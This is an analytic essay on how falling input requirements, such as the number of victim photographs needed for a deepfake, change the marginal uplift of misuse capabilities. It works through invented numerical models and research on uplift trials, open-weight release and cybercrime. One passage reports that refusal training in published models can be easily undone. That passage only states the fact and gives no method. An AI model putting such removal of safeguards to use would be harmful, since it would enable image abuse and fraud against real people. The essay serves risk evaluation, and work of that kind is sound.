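# How Falling Input Requirements Change the Marginal Uplift of a Misuse Capability

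## What input requirements and marginal uplift are

Misusing a technology takes material about the victim, some skill, time, money and equipment. An input requirement is the minimum amount of one of these that an attack needs to work. Marginal uplift is how much a particular system, usually an AI system, adds to what attackers could already do, or to the harm one should expect from them. Both ideas apply when a new system makes an attack easier to mount without making it any better.

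Face-swap video is an example, in which software puts one person's face on another and keeps the expression, pose and lighting of the original footage. Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, trace the public alarm about it to the end of 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. The method needed many pictures. In a 2018 NPR interview, which ran as KQED's *Deepfakes*, the journalist Samantha Cole described an algorithm that learned a face from hundreds of photos in a few hours. The Daily Dot reported that it usually took hundreds to thousands of images of one individual. These are journalists' round numbers, so they are only a rough guide. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the original technique required separate training for each pair of people, which is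 why it needed so many images.

By October 2026, one picture of a person was enough to swap them into a video. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can work from one picture because it has already learned from many other faces. It runs at 20 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, and its output stays stable for videos of up to ten minutes.

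Suppose the best fake anyone can make is no better than it was in 2018. (This is a simplification. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that AI-generated content has become harder to tell from real media.) An evaluator who compares the best output before and after will report no change, while one who counts the people able to make a passable fake, and the people whose faces they could use, will report a very large change. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) favour the second measure, at least as a starting point. They argue that deepfakes that needed thousands of hours of video would be much less disruptive than ones that a system can base on 32 video frames, and they call data efficiency "a crucial parameter in judging misuse potential". They add that the net effect also depends on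 how far defences improve.

Part of the difficulty is the word "uplift" itself, which leading organisations define in contradictory ways, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance that comes from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute uses the word for what bad actors might do with AI when carrying out real harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant a change in performance from one version of a model to the next. Under OpenAI's usage, the one-photograph case could count as no uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit model of the risk. That seems right, and building such a model requires defining its terms first.

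### Capabilities, requirements and pools

A misuse capability is the ability to produce a stated harmful result to a stated standard, such as a cloned voice that a relative accepts on the phone. The amount of input required depends on the standard. A face-swap clip that passes for ten seconds on a small screen takes less than one that holds up through a long video call, so no one can say how many photographs a face swap needs without first specifying what it has to achieve.

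An input requirement is the least amount of one input that suffices for a misuse capability when the other inputs stay fixed. The inputs are of five kinds:

- Target data means recordings or images of the particular person whom the attacker wants to imitate, like the single picture in the system of Luo and colleagues. The 1,000 hours of film footage on which they trained their model do not count, since the developers gathered it once and no user has to gather it again.
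- Skill might be the ability to train a model and repair its mistakes. Many current tools call for no technical expertise, according to Bengio and colleagues.
- Time includes the few hours of computation in Cole's account.
- Money could be a month's subscription to a commercial voice service.
- Equipment could be a graphics card.

An input requirement assumes that the other inputs stay fixed. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that users can adapt an image generator to depict one identifiable person with as few as 20 images and about 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer. A slower computer would take longer, and a closer likeness may require more images. One input can also replace another. According to the press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, underground marketplaces now sell ready-made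 AI tools that lower the skill an attack takes. Buyers of these tools are in effect substituting money for skill. Saying only that a capability "needs one photograph" therefore leaves out most of what an evaluator would want to know.

The binding requirement is the one that stops a would-be attacker. Someone in 2018 with a fast computer, a working knowledge of the software and four holiday photos of a former partner lacked only enough target data, so a cheaper computer would not have helped. For someone with a thousand pictures but no idea how to train a model, the binding requirement was skill. The same technical advance can therefore help one person enormously and another not at all.

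The attacker pool consists of the people who meet every requirement of a misuse capability and are willing to use it. In 2018, for example, these were hobbyists who had capable computers and free evenings and were willing to humiliate an actress. The target pool consists of the people or systems an attacker could use the capability against, given the data available about them. Cole named celebrities, porn performers and politicians, all of whom have large numbers of public pictures. Gizmodo described the earlier need for many photographs as a "roadblock" that let potential victims protect themselves by being careful about what they shared. Target data, unlike other inputs such as skill, links the two pools, because whether an attacker has enough pictures depends on the victim as well as the attacker, and the same person may be able to fake a film star but not a colleague.

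The baseline is what attackers could do without the system being assessed, using everything else available to them, such as older voice-cloning software or a talented human mimic. Marginal uplift is how much the system increases capability or expected harm over that baseline. If a new voice service is used in 50 successful frauds a year, and the same people would have committed 40 of them with older software, the marginal uplift is 10 frauds a year. Evaluators disagree about what belongs in the baseline, and the choice can greatly change the uplift they measure.

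### The best attack, the number of attackers and the harm

These terms distinguish three questions that people often conflate when discussing misuse: how good the best attack is, how many people can mount an adequate one, and how much harm follows.

A lower input requirement can increase the number of able attackers even if the skill requirement stays the same. In an invented town, 200 people would each make a fake video of a particular person they hold a grudge against, if they had the means. Twenty of them have the necessary skill. A passable fake takes 500 images of the victim, and ten of the 200 intended victims have that many online. If the attackers' skill is unrelated to how many images of their victims are online, the expected number of people with both the skill and enough images is one. A new system then lowers the requirement to one image, which 190 of the intended victims have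 online. With the skill requirement unchanged, the expected number of able attackers rises from 1 to 19.

The best fake in town, which a film studio could make from thousands of images, scores 90 out of 100 for realism both before and after the change. Each attacker who can make a fake tries once a year. The average success rate falls from 60% before the change to 40% afterwards, because fakes made from one image are cruder.

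| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Realism of the best fake, out of 100 | 90 | 90 |
| People able to make a passable fake of their chosen victim | 1 | 19 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 60% | 40% |
| Expected successful attacks a year | 0.6 | 7.6 |

The best attack is no better than before and the average attack is worse, but the number of successful attacks rises almost thirteenfold. All 18 newcomers already had the skill and lacked only the required images. The lower image requirement changes nothing for the 180 people without the skill until someone makes the software easier to use.

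A larger number of able attackers need not mean more harm. In the town, the yearly number of successful attacks would stay at 0.6 if the success rate dropped to about 3%. Such a drop is conceivable, because people who know that a single picture is enough for a fake may stop believing videos, which is one form of the defensive improvement that Tucker and colleagues had in mind. Disbelief protects well against a fraudster who needs the victim to think a call is real, but it does much less for someone whose face appears in a pornographic fake, because the humiliation may not depend on anyone being fooled. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about sexual material involving children, which is harmful even when viewers correctly identify it as synthetic.

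For real deepfakes, the last row of such a table is mostly blank. Bengio and colleagues report a rising number of recorded incidents, but most of the evidence comes from incident databases, and victims of fraud or abuse often don't come forward out of embarrassment or fear. They conclude that the lack of systematic data makes it difficult to say how much AI increases the overall risk. An evaluator may therefore have good evidence that an input requirement has fallen and a rough idea of how many more people now meet it, but very little evidence of what those people did.

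### Uplift to one person and uplift to a population

Individual uplift is the change in one person's chance of success when they gain access to a system. Population uplift is the change in the total number of attacks and the total harm when a whole society gains access. A novice whose chance of producing a convincing voice clone goes from 5% to 50% gets a large individual uplift. The population uplift, if any, depends on how many such novices there are and what they want.

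Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, offer a way to write down the connection, although they do not use the words "individual" and "population". Their models of cyberattacks have four factors: the number of actors $N$, the attempts each actor makes in a year $a$, the probability that an attempt succeeds $p$, and the damage from a successful attack $d$. Expected yearly harm is the product of the four. With a subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the world with AI, the change in harm is

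$$\frac{H_1}{H_0} = \frac{N_1 a_1}{N_0 a_0} \times \frac{p_1}{p_0} \times \frac{d_1}{d_0}.$$

They call the first ratio volume uplift and the second efficacy uplift. In the invented town, volume uplift is 19, efficacy uplift is about 0.67, and damage per attack is unchanged, which gives the thirteenfold rise.

Nobody in the town does worse under the new system, even though the efficacy uplift is 0.67. The one original attacker can still use 500 images and succeed 60% of the time, while the 18 newcomers go from no chance to an average of about 39%. The overall average falls only because the mix of attackers has changed. An evaluator who tracked only the success rate of attacks would wrongly conclude that the new system had made attackers less effective.

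Controlled trials usually measure individual uplift by randomly assigning participants to work with or without an AI system and comparing the results. Such a trial can be excellent evidence about $p$ for the kind of person who took part, but it doesn't measure the other factors, and it can miss the effect of a falling input requirement. Suppose a trial recruits skilled people from the town and, to be fair to both groups, gives everyone 500 images of the person to imitate. Both groups succeed 60% of the time, so the trial finds no uplift. If everyone had received one image instead, the group without the new system would have failed entirely. The result depends on which inputs the researchers supply, and because trials ordinarily give participants what the task needs, they will tend to hide the effect of needing less.

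A large individual uplift in a trial can also overstate the gain across the population, because few people may want to carry out the attack or some other requirement may still stop them. A fraudster with a perfect voice clone, for example, still needs a way to receive the money. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* treats an AI capability as neutral in itself and risky only through an actor's intentions and actions. Trial participants attempt the task because researchers recruited them, so their results don't measure how many people outside the trial would attempt it unprompted, or how often. Even for $p$, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task and model.

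Expert judgement, the usual substitute, is weakest on these same factors. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change each factor in one ransomware scenario. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that some of this difference may be an artefact, since probabilities cannot exceed one and counts have no upper limit. Across the nine scenarios they modelled, no single factor stood out as the main driver of the increase in harm. This result is weak, because language models replaced the experts in eight of the scenarios and the paper presents its numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. Still, it does not support the habit of testing $p$ and assuming that the other factors will follow.

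If nobody could mount the attack before, $N_0$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Murray and colleagues run into this problem with attacks that do not yet occur, and they regard choosing credible absolute numbers for them as a different kind of task from estimating a relative change. The difference $H_1 - H_0$ still makes sense, but it depends almost entirely on a guess about how many people will mount an attack that none of them has yet had the chance to attempt.

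## How output quality depends on the amount of input

To estimate how many more people could mount an attack, an evaluator needs to know how the quality of the result varies with the input that has become less of an obstacle. A requirement curve plots output quality against the amount of one input. Tucker and colleagues studied training data as the input. They write the curve as $f(d)$, the performance that a system reaches with a quantity of data $d$. They assume that more data always improves performance and that, beyond some point, each extra item helps less than the one before. For a face swap made by the 2018 method, $d$ was roughly the number of pictures of the victim.

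The studies that Tucker and colleagues reviewed disagree about the exact shape of the curve relating performance to data. Several found a power law, with performance proportional to the amount of data raised to some power, provided the model grows with the data. Another found that performance rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, and in an experiment that kept the model the same size, more data barely helped. Researchers have also measured curves for voice cloning and face synthesis. The argument below works for any continuous curve that keeps rising.

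### The access effect and the performance effect

Tucker and colleagues treat an improvement in data efficiency as a change in how much data a user effectively has. They give three versions:

- $f(d+c)$, with $c>0$. Every user gets the equivalent of $c$ extra items. This may suit transfer learning, in which a system learns from one body of data and then does better on another.
- $f(a \cdot d)$, with $a>1$. Every item counts for $a$ items, as it might if a better sensor had recorded it.
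- $f(g(d))$, where $g$ is any continuous, rising function with $g(d)>d$. This is the general form.

Someone with $d$ images now has the equivalent of $g(d)$, which is more than $d$, and since $f$ is increasing, $f(g(d))>f(d)$. The same images therefore give a better fake, which is the performance effect. Because $g$ is continuous and $g(d)>d$, there is also a slightly smaller number $d'$ for which $g(d') \geq d$, and so $f(g(d')) \geq f(d)$. Fewer images therefore give a fake at least as good as before, which is the access effect. Tucker and colleagues give data efficiency so much weight in judging misuse because of this second effect, since the chance that at least one actor is malicious grows with the number who can reach a capability.

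On a graph, these are the same movement of one curve, which can be read as a shift to the left or a shift upwards. An improvement that gives new people access to the capability therefore normally also helps those who already had it. The invented town, where the best fake scored 90 before and after, was a special case because its film studio had either hit a ceiling or had nothing to gain from the new method.

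The size of the performance effect is hard to guess from a headline about how few images a method needs. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 on an invented curve, $f(d)=d/(d+40)$, where $d$ is the number of images, and a fake is adequate at 0.8. The old method needs 160 images, since $160/200=0.8$. If a new method needs only one, it could be adding the equivalent of 159 images to whatever the user has ($c=159$) or making each image count for 160 ($a=160$).

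| Images of the victim | Old method | New method, $c=159$ | New method, $a=160$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.799 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.024 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.801 | 0.889 |
| 160 | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.998 |

A developer could truthfully advertise either version as working from one image. But an attacker with 160 images gets 0.89 from the additive version and 0.998 from the multiplicative one. That gap may matter more than it seems, because small improvements near a ceiling can have large effects, as Tucker and colleagues point out. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of successes before the first failure is $p/(1-p)$. Suppose quality is the chance that a fake survives one look from a suspicious viewer. This attacker's fakes used to survive four looks on average. The additive version raises this to eight, and the multiplicative version to 640. The difference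 might hardly be noticeable to someone who posts a single clip, but it certainly would be to someone who keeps up a false identity through months of video calls.

The top row of the table is a reason to doubt the additive version, at least for target data. It shows a quality of 0.799 for a user with no picture of the victim, but no system can produce the likeness of a private person it has no information about.

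A second image is also worth much more under the multiplicative version, where it adds 0.089, than under the additive version, where it adds 0.001. On this curve, the multiplicative version raises the value of another image only for someone who has two or fewer, so Tucker and colleagues' generalisation that it raises the marginal value of data doesn't always hold. For anyone with more images, the curve is already so flat that the next one adds less than it did under the old method.

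Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured something very like $g(d)$, though for computer code. They trained language models to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch, and others had already been through pre-training, a long first stage of learning from general text. For each pre-trained model, they worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to do equally well. When Python was scarce, this "effective data transferred" followed a simple formula:

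$$D_T = k \, d^{\alpha} N^{\beta}$$

Here $d$ is the amount of Python supplied, $N$ is the size of the model and $k$ is a constant, so $g(d)=d+D_T$. If $\alpha$ were 0, everyone would get the same bonus, as in the additive version, and if $\alpha$ were 1, the bonus would be proportional to what the user already had, as in the multiplicative version. The measured value was 0.18, which is much closer to additive. At that value, ten times as much Python brought about one and a half times the bonus. If we use 0.18 in the invented example and set the constant so that one image still gives 0.8, an attacker with 160 images gets 0.93. Results for code may not apply to faces, and Hernandez and colleagues tested no other target.

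They also found a case where the assumption that $g(d)>d$ fails. When small models had plenty of Python data, pre-training made them worse than models trained from scratch. An attacker in the equivalent position, with thousands of pictures and a working older method, would do best to keep using that method, so they would gain nothing from the new one.

### What "works from one image" leaves open

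Before "works from one image" means anything, the standard for the capability has to fix a quality threshold, a success rate and a use.

The amount of input needed can depend heavily on the quality standard. If the standard in the invented example rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the old method needs 360 images, the multiplicative version needs three, and the additive version needs 201. How fast a requirement falls also depends on the standard. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running language models, cites an estimate that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3.2-fold on another.

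Whether an output meets a quality threshold also depends on who judges it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of results from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that US adults correctly identified about 71% of images from early versions of one AI image generator. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%. Guessing would give about 50%, so recent images come close to meeting the standard "an ordinary adult can't tell that this is synthetic". A victim's sister would apply a stricter standard because she knows what the victim looks like.

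A score can depend heavily on the success rate chosen, as the evaluation organisation METR's measure of AI agents shows. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates agents by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. METR fits one curve to each agent's results and uses it to estimate the task lengths at which the agent should succeed 50% and 80% of the time. The 80% length is considerably shorter. METR doesn't report a 99% figure, partly because measuring it would take many more tasks. Finding how many photographs give a 99% success rate would be difficult for the same reason, since it takes about 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1%.

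An average success rate can also hide who is at risk. METR found that on tasks of roughly the length where GPT-5 succeeds half the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If a face generator that works half the time behaved like this, some people would be safe from it however often an attacker tried, while it would work on others every time.

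Finally, the number of tries an attacker gets depends on the use. Suppose that each fake made from one photograph has a 20% chance of being good enough, independently of the others. Someone who makes ten clips in private and publishes the best one has an 89% chance of getting an adequate fake. A live call allows only one try, so the chance is 20%. With the same system, one photograph is arguably enough for the clip but not for the call.

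### When the input is computing power

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, adapted the model of Tucker and colleagues to the computing power used to train AI. An investment of $i$ dollars buys $f_h(i)$ computing operations, and an algorithm turns these into performance $f_a(f_h(i))$. Both functions improve over time. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost of using AI at a fixed level of performance has also been falling quickly, by about 13-fold a year since 2023 according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

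The same two effects follow, and Pilz and colleagues use them to work out who gets a new capability and when. They imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget, and a "Capability X" that appears once performance passes some threshold. At first none of them can reach the threshold. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches it first, then the company and eventually the individual. By then the large investor is well ahead, because the same improvements raise its performance too. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will generally appear first among a few large developers, and that society can use the time before they spread to prepare defences.

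This conclusion is weaker when performance has a ceiling. Once the leader's results can hardly improve, further efficiency gains mostly help those behind. Generated still images may already be near that point, if ordinary adults can barely tell the newest ones from photographs.

The account needs a more basic change before it fits target data. An attacker can buy more computing power and reuse it on the next victim, but target data is specific to each victim. An ex-partner with a phone full of pictures has more data on that victim than a criminal gang with a data centre, and the gang can't buy pictures that nobody has taken. Attackers therefore can't be put in a single ranking by wealth, and as the requirement falls, the order in which victims become exposed depends largely on how much material about them exists.

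### Who pays for the general model

A system that needs one picture of the victim still depends on a great deal of data about other people. The system of Luo and colleagues, for example, was trained on 1,000 hours of film footage. Part of the data requirement has shifted from each target to the training of a general model. In experiments with code, Hernandez and colleagues found that making the model ten times larger helped about as much as having 100 times more Python code.

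This can lower the attacker's costs even while total costs go up. Suppose an old method costs $50 per victim, and a new one costs $1 million to develop and then 50 cents per victim. If development is included, the new method is cheaper only after about 20,200 victims. But the developer has already paid the million, probably for some legitimate purpose, so the attacker saves money from the first victim.

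There is a limit to how much upstream training can replace. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, fitted an equation for a language model's error $L$ after $u$ steps of general training and further training on $d$ items of the data of interest:

$$L = (A u^{-r} + G)\, d^{-s} + E$$

The constants $A$, $r$, $s$ and $E$ come from the fit. As $u$ grows without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero, leaving $G$, the "transfer gap". If $G$ is above zero, the model still benefits from more specific data no matter how much general training it has had. Of the five datasets that Barnett tried, recent mathematics papers had the smallest gap (0.17) and biographies of invented people had by far the largest (2.57). There is a loose parallel with private individuals, since general training can teach a model what faces have in common but not what a particular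 stranger looks like. However, Barnett used one model and no images, and a cat's genome, which ought to be very remote from English text, had a fairly small gap.

When a face swap took hundreds of pictures, the victim had some control over the scarce input. Now that one picture is enough, the scarce input is the general model, so whoever trained that model controls access. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers it only through an online service, it can monitor use, ban customers and add safeguards. According to Pilz and colleagues, this control can end if someone steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or if the developer publishes them.

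Once a model's weights are published, they can't be recalled. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that monitoring and bans stop working once people can run a model privately, and that users can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. For some kinds of image abuse, it is largely too late to restrict access at the source. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that modified image generators with published weights have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

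For other capabilities, keeping the best models private may delay public access by only months. AISI found that the leading open models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking and an average of four months on AI capabilities overall. Neither source covers the lag in face or voice synthesis, which could be quite different.

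Restricting the publication of model weights has a drawback too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that published weights let countries and organisations without specialised chips adapt models they could never have trained, and that this benefit is inseparable from the risk. Published weights also let an attacker with an ordinary computer get past the same hardware barrier.

The performance effect matters as much as the access effect to a developer deciding whether to publish. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it with further training, rather than by how it behaves on release. In the invented example, both versions of the new method would score 0.8 in a test with one photograph. Only a test with many photographs would show that one version lets an attacker who has many photographs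 make a nearly perfect fake.

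## How a lower requirement turns into more attackers

A requirement curve gives the quality that one attacker can reach with a given input. To estimate how many attackers there will be, an evaluator also needs to know how many people have each input and how many of them would use it. The simplest model starts with $M$ people who want to do a particular kind of harm and multiplies by the share who meet each requirement:

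$$N_{\text{able}} = M \times s_{\text{data}} \times s_{\text{skill}} \times s_{\text{hardware}}$$

Suppose 100,000 people would like to make a fake video of someone they know. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The fake takes 300 photographs of the victim, which 5% of these people can gather. Only 2% have the skill, and 30% have a good enough computer. If these three things are unrelated, 30 people can make the fake. If a new method needs only one photograph, which 95% of the people have, the number rises to 570.

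Now suppose a company had already turned the software into a simple app running on its own servers, so that skill and hardware no longer mattered. The same drop from 300 photographs to one would then have a much larger effect.

| | 300 photographs | One photograph | Ratio | People added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and hardware needed | 30 | 570 | 19 | 540 |
| Neither needed | 5,000 | 95,000 | 19 | 90,000 |

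The ratio is 19 in both cases because the other shares cancel out. An evaluator who reported only "a 19-fold increase" would leave out whether that meant 540 new people or 90,000.

The share of the overall increase due to the photographs also depends on the order in which the requirements fall. Of the 94,970 people added in going from 30 to 95,000, the lower photograph requirement accounts for 540 if it comes first and 90,000 if it comes last. Murray and colleagues divided up similar increases in their models of cyberattacks by comparing the logarithms of the changes, which gives the same answer in any order. By that method, the photographs account for about 37% of the increase here, and skill and hardware account for the rest. This is a sensible way to divide the increase, but it shouldn't reassure a developer who is about to release a one-photograph method when the app already exists, because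 that release would still add 90,000 people.

### When skill, equipment and data go together

The assumption that the three requirements are unrelated is probably wrong. In the example, 600 people have both the skill and the hardware. If the new method still requires both, its effect depends on how many of those 600 could already gather 300 photographs.

Someone who can train a model may also be good at collecting photographs from the web. If half of the 600 could collect enough, the number of able people would rise from 300 to 570, which is less than double. But the people with the most photographs of a victim may be relatives and former partners, few of whom can train a model. If only 1% of the 600 had enough photographs, the number would rise from 6 to 570, a 95-fold increase. Both cases are consistent with 5% of the whole 100,000 having enough photographs, so a survey that measured each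 requirement separately couldn't tell them apart.

Given the three percentages, the number of people able to carry out the attack could be anywhere from zero to 2,000, both before and after the change. It is 2,000 if all the skilled people also have the hardware and the photographs. In that case, the new method adds nobody, because everyone who lacks the photographs also lacks the skill.

A correlation between skill and hardware, by contrast, can increase the number of people added without changing the ratio. Hobbyists who can train models usually own a suitable computer. If all 2,000 skilled people owned one, and photographs were unrelated to both skill and hardware, the number would go from 100 to 1,900. The ratio is still 19, but the change adds 1,800 people instead of 540. None of these correlations matters once the app exists, since only one requirement is left.

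### From being able to attacking

Most people who could commit a given crime don't. A person joins the attackers only if the expected gain exceeds the cost and the risk. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a game-theoretic study of telecoms security, expresses this condition for an attacker of type $t$ as

$$\frac{\nu_t^2\,\Theta^2}{2c_t} - F_t - A_t > 0$$

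Here $\Theta$ is what the available routes of attack yield given the current defences, $\nu_t$ reflects the attacker's capability or how much they value the result, and $c_t$ measures how costly effort is. $F_t$ is the one-off cost of developing the attack, and $A_t$ is the expected cost of getting caught. A lower input requirement can reduce $F_t$ if attackers meet it once, as when they learn a skill, or $c_t$ if they must meet it for every attack. It does not directly change $A_t$.

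Suppose a fraud would bring in $1,000 after the cost of effort (the first term), the equipment and training cost $3,000, and the would-be fraudster puts the expected cost of arrest at $600. They would expect to lose $2,600, so they stay out. If equipment and training fall to $100, they expect to gain $300 and may go ahead. A more cautious person who puts the expected cost of arrest at $1,200 would stay out even if the equipment and training were free.

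In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley used a similar condition to explain why most possible attacks never happen. About two billion people were online at the time, and most of them ignored most security precautions, yet not all of them were regularly harmed. Herley argued that an attacker who wants money needs the average gain to exceed the average cost, counting failed attempts. That cost includes finding victims worth attacking, carrying out the attack, and turning access into money.

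Finding the right victims is hard. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. Herley calculates that the attacker must then find a visible sign about 500 times as common among the worthwhile victims as among everyone else. His figures for mammograms imply that a positive result is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it. A lower target-data requirement makes more people usable as victims, but it doesn't show which of them have money and would hand it over.

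Getting paid is often harder still. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves use "money mules", people who receive a reversible transfer and send the money on in an irreversible form. A mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concluded that the number of mules, rather than stolen passwords, limited theft from bank accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes the same pattern across several measurement studies. The resources for starting an attack are cheap and easy to expand, but ways of cashing out are scarce and slow to grow. If a country's mules can handle 1,000 payments a year, then 19 times as many fraudsters will mostly be competing for the same 1,000 payments.

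Herley stresses that this reasoning applies only to attackers who want money. Someone who wants to humiliate a former partner already has a victim and doesn't need to get paid. So the number of people able to do it is probably a much better guide to the number of attackers for harassment than for fraud, although fear of the law will still deter some people.

AI may also have weakened part of the argument as it applies to fraud. Herley distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost barely rises with the number of victims, from attacks that take effort for each victim. Researching someone and writing them a tailored message belonged to the second kind. According to his earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who make this effort have to concentrate on victims who are visibly valuable. If software does the research and writing, attackers can be less selective.

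The same thing could happen with hacking. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarises a toy model by Carlini and colleagues. In the model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building a way to exploit it. At a profit of $20 per victim, an attack that costs $50,000 to develop needs 2,500 victims to break even, while one that costs $500 needs only 25. Programs with few users then become worth attacking. But the model takes the profit per victim as given, so it leaves out the problem of getting paid.

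### Skill that was already for sale

Criminals have been selling skills to each other for years, but the model above treats skill as something a person either has or lacks. *Cybercrime-as-a-Service* describes 25 activities in a cyberattack that sellers can offer as services. If the missing skill is cheap to buy, an AI system that supplies it adds fewer attackers than we would estimate from the skill requirement alone.

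*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) quotes a 2023 forum post by a seller offering to make fake nude images for a dollar each. Customers who trusted the seller needed neither skill nor hardware, which puts them in the bottom row of the table. A tool that taught people to make the images would have changed little for these customers, but a drop in the number of photographs needed could have changed a great deal.

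Hughes and colleagues draw a more encouraging conclusion from the same post. They argue that people would hardly pay for such images if mainstream image generators made them freely, so the safeguards must have had some effect, and they suggest tracking the price as a measure of how well safeguards work. Both readings could be right, since a casual harasser may be put off by having to find a criminal forum and trust a stranger on it, even though a one-dollar price won't stop a determined one.

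In their main study, they looked for signs that AI was bringing novices into cybercrime. They selected 97,895 AI-related threads, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of over 100 million posts on underground forums and chat channels. They analysed 3,203 of these threads closely, and later added data up to July 2026. They found little evidence that AI had lowered the skill barrier. Ready-made scripts were more useful to novices than AI coding assistants were, while the assistants saved some time for people who could already program. Many newcomers also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot didn't give them.

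In 2026, using AI for ordinary programming became common on the forums, but beginners complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful out of it. Hughes and colleagues also kept seeing people announce that they had finished a project with AI and then complain that they couldn't make money from it, as Herley's account would predict.

AI was adopted most in schemes that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, more output didn't reliably bring more income. Operators of spam websites responded to falling revenues by producing more pages, which crowded the market further, and some romance scammers reported losing victims to chatbots.

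These forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about closed criminal groups or governments. Hughes and colleagues argue that if novices were succeeding with AI, someone would be selling tools or guides based on that success. That is reasonable, but a person who gets everything they need from a chatbot has less reason to visit a forum. The study could therefore have missed the novices it was meant to detect.

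The EU's cybersecurity agency is more worried. It thinks AI is also shortening the time attackers need to exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). The two findings are compatible, because existing criminals could attack faster and more often even if hardly anyone new joins in.

### A trial in which cheaper information was not enough

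A randomised trial can show whether a novice who used AI would have failed without it, which forum posts can't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance on tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off.

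Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant ($P = 0.759$).

One explanation is that hands-on skill was the binding requirement, so better information helped people start but not finish. Several results fit this. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, although this difference fell just short of significance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which makes sense if they needed to see how to do things. But information was still part of the problem, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA.

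The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling the results across tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also well over a year old now. However, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find.

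Even if the models made no difference to the final result, the extra progress matters for the future. Suppose better information leaves many more people lacking only hands-on skill. If automated equipment later removes the need for that skill, they all become capable at once. Likewise, in the photograph example, the same improvement added 540 people while other requirements remained and 90,000 once they were gone.

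### How much harm each newcomer does

More attackers will do less additional harm than their numbers suggest if the newcomers are less effective or less determined than the people they join. Suppose there are $R$ times as many attackers as before, and each newcomer does a fraction $r$ of the yearly harm that an established attacker does. If the established attackers carry on as before, total harm is multiplied by

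$$1 + (R-1)\,r$$

With $R = 19$, harm rises 19-fold if newcomers are as harmful as established attackers, 2.8-fold if they are a tenth as harmful, and by 18% if they are a hundredth as harmful. Harm doubles if each newcomer does just under 6% of the harm of an established attacker.

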